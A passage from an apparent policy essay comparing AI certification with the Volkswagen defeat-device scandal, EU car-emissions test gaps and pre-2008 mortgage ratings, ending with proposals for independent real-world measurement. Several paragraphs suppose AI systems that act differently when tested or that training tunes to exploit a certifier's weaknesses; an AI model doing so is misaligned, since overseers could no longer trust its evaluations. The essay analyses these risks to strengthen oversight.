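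Volkswagen went further and committed fraud. Its diesel cars contained software, known as a *defeat device*, that recognised laboratory tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. The fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, so it does not explain the gap in CO₂ figures.

On-road testing exposed Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, in the United States with portable emissions equipment. In 2014 they reported that one of the Volkswagens had emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. Volkswagen then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal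 charges in the United States.

The boundary between legal optimisation and fraud is not always clear. Several carmakers reduced pollution controls in cold or hot weather and argued that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that software which kept the controls fully active only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device, which EU law permits only in narrow circumstances. Training could make an AI system's behaviour depend on test conditions in a similar way, without any engineer intending it.

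### What road measurements changed

The EU replaced the old laboratory test with a longer one with higher driving speeds, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It applied to new models from 2017 and to nearly all new cars from 2018. The gap shrank at first, but then grew again. In German data, the ICCT found that it rose from about 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018 to about 14 per cent for those registered in 2022.

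A separate reform required new models to pass a nitrogen oxide test on public roads. Regulators at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, then tightened this. Diesel cars approved under the road test emit far less nitrogen oxide in normal driving than the previous generation. The route and traffic vary, so manufacturers cannot as easily design a car around one predictable sequence of speeds.

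New cars now also record their own fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for vehicles registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars used about 20 per cent more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, used about three and a half times as much fuel as their official figures.

Much of the error for plug-in hybrids came from an assumption about how often drivers charge them. The official procedure uses a standard curve to estimate the share of distance driven on electricity, but many drivers charge their cars less often than the curve implies. This closely resembles a blind spot in a reference world model, because one wrong estimate of human behaviour favoured plug-in hybrids from every maker. A longer or more precise laboratory test could not have found the error, because the missing information was about how owners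 charge their cars at home. The EU has begun to lower the assumed share of electric driving, starting with new models in 2025.

Even a better test can give makers a new incentive to distort the results. Makers had benefited from low figures under the old test. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some were inflating their figures under the new one, the WLTP, because those figures would set the starting point for later reduction targets.

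### Mortgage securities designed for a rating

Before 2008, investors around the world relied on three rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, to judge securities built from mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of loans and divide the payments into layers called *tranches*. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only if losses were very large. Banks also built collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) by pooling lower tranches from many of these securities and dividing them into new tranches. Financial rules often treated securities with the top rating, AAA, as very safe, so a rating model affected many institutions that had never examined the loans.

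The agencies published their criteria, and S&P also distributed its CDO software, so a bank could test the effect of changing the mix of assets or the size of the tranches before it asked for a rating. Banks usually wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accepted the lowest interest on it. In 2009, Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz studied similar securities built from company loans and found that their structures were very uniform, as one would expect if banks designed them to meet the same criteria.

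The rating of a top tranche depends heavily on how likely the loans are to default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if at least 16 default. If defaults are independent, the chance that the tranche loses money is about 1 in 27,000.

Now suppose house prices have a 1 in 20 chance of falling. If they fall, each loan has a 24 per cent chance of default; otherwise, each has a 4 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but the top tranche now loses money about 1 time in 20. A bank can select loans whose average risk looks low and still produce a very dangerous tranche if the model underestimates their shared exposure to house prices.

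The agencies allowed for some correlation between defaults, but set it too low. Much of their data came from years when house prices were rising, and they gave too little weight to the possibility that prices would fall across the whole United States. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by the US Congress, reported that Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit histories) before it developed a model specifically for such securities in late 2006.

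The Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 36,346 structured-finance tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been rated AAA.

The downgrades show that many ratings were unreliable, but the AAA tranches lost less money than the downgrades suggest. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that AAA tranches of ordinary private mortgage securities had lost only about 2 per cent on average by 2013. CDOs built from mortgage securities did much worse, which fits the arithmetic above, because a CDO pools tranches that are all likely to fail in the same housing slump.

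### Fees, rating shopping and overruled models

The agencies' incentives are another explanation for the failed ratings, besides errors in the models. The banks that created the securities paid the agencies, so an agency with strict standards could lose business. A bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and use the most favourable one, which is called *rating shopping*. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which supports this explanation. But many tranches with two or three ratings were also downgraded. Ratings from several agencies gave limited protection when the agencies made similar assumptions about house prices.

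John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs and reported in 2012 that one leading rating agency had often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Staff were apparently overriding the model in the banks' favor. A more accurate estimate of correlation would not have prevented this or corrected false information about borrowers' incomes.

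These explanations are compatible, and the data can't easily separate them. A bank might choose an agency because the agency's model had an error that suited the bank, and the agency might be slow to correct the error because it would lose clients. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a shared rating system can fail, but weaker evidence about how much damage comes from optimising against a model alone.

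Mass downgrades of subprime securities began in July 2007. Investors learned from them that the old ratings were wrong, but the securities were no safer as a result. Some institutions then had to sell the securities or hold more capital, which added to the pressure on prices. In 2010 Congress ordered US regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. S&P and Moody's later paid about $1.4 billion and $864 million, respectively, to settle claims by US authorities. Issuers still usually pay for the ratings of their own securities.

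### How far the analogy with AI certification goes

| Case | Pressure to exploit the error | How the failures were related | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | None | One cause, but rare failures spread over months | Days after discovery, though the search for affected runs took weeks |
| Satellite catalogues | None | Both calculations were wrong about the same objects | Weeks, with a first correction that was also wrong |
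| CO₂ tests for cars | Strong | Gaps grew across the industry, but harm accumulated gradually | More than a decade before a new test, and older cars stayed in use |
| Mortgage ratings | Strong | Many ratings failed together when house prices fell | Downgrades within about two years, but no repair for securities already sold |

The emissions case most clearly supports the concern about optimisation. The gap grew from 9 to 42 per cent under nearly the same test, so checking the test's accuracy in 2001 would have given a regulator little idea of how misleading it would be by 2015. A certifier's accuracy on today's AI systems may likewise be a poor guide to its accuracy on systems that developers later design to pass it.

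AI training could also find a certifier's weaknesses much faster. Car makers took years of engineering to discover which test conditions helped them, while a training process can try millions of small changes to a policy. However, a trick that worked on a 20-minute car test might fail against a verifier that examines a wide range of situations.

Mortgage ratings support the concern that a shared error can cause many failures at once, but only when there is also a shared hazard. The agencies' error stayed hidden while house prices rose, and then one event exposed it in thousands of securities. The CO₂ figures were also wrong across the industry, but no single event turned that error into a sudden disaster. A fleet of AI systems could resemble either case, depending on whether they all meet a hazard at the same time.

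Certification would have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies if developers chose and paid their certifier. The conflict would be weaker if a regulator assigned the certifier and paid it from a common fund. In either case, a formally correct verifier would offer little protection if officials could raise the permitted level of harm for an important company.

AI systems may be easier to fix than cars or securities, because a developer can often update or withdraw software within days, as Irregular did with its test. But in the satellite case the first correction was also wrong, which is a reason to try a corrected world model on part of the fleet first.

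### Measuring assumptions before harm occurs

People found these errors by consulting something outside the shared component, such as records of what the models had done, the catalogue's own definitions, fuel receipts or exhaust measurements. For the mortgage ratings, the decisive evidence was the defaults, and by then investors already owned the securities. Real-world measurement is a much better remedy if it can expose a false assumption before it causes harm.

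In the bridge example, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of serious crashes is below the limit of one per million would take about 3 million winter crossings without one. Checking the assumption about ice requires far fewer crossings. Suppose the regulator inspects 100 randomly chosen winter crossings. The world model predicts an average of 0.5 icy crossings per 100, while the true average is 5. The regulator would find three or more icy crossings only about 1 per cent of the time if the model were right, but 88 per cent of the time at the true rate. A few days of measurement could therefore reveal an error that might take several winters of crashes to become obvious.

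The people who make these measurements should be independent of the developers and of the world model's data. A sample of bridges chosen by the vehicle makers might leave out the coldest ones. Some measurements should also come from approved systems in use, as they now do for cars, because owners may send vehicles to places that planners did not expect.

This approach suits hazards that people can name and observe, such as ice, electric driving or an open internet connection. It suits a general-purpose AI agent less well, because the agent's world model might contain thousands of assumptions about people and institutions. A regulator could start with the assumptions that the most approvals depend on, which the verifier could find by changing one assumption at a time and counting how many systems would then fail. In the bridge example, if the rate of ice were raised from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,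 every approved system that keeps its speed would fail, so that rate would rank near the top. This method would miss any assumption that nobody has written into the model.
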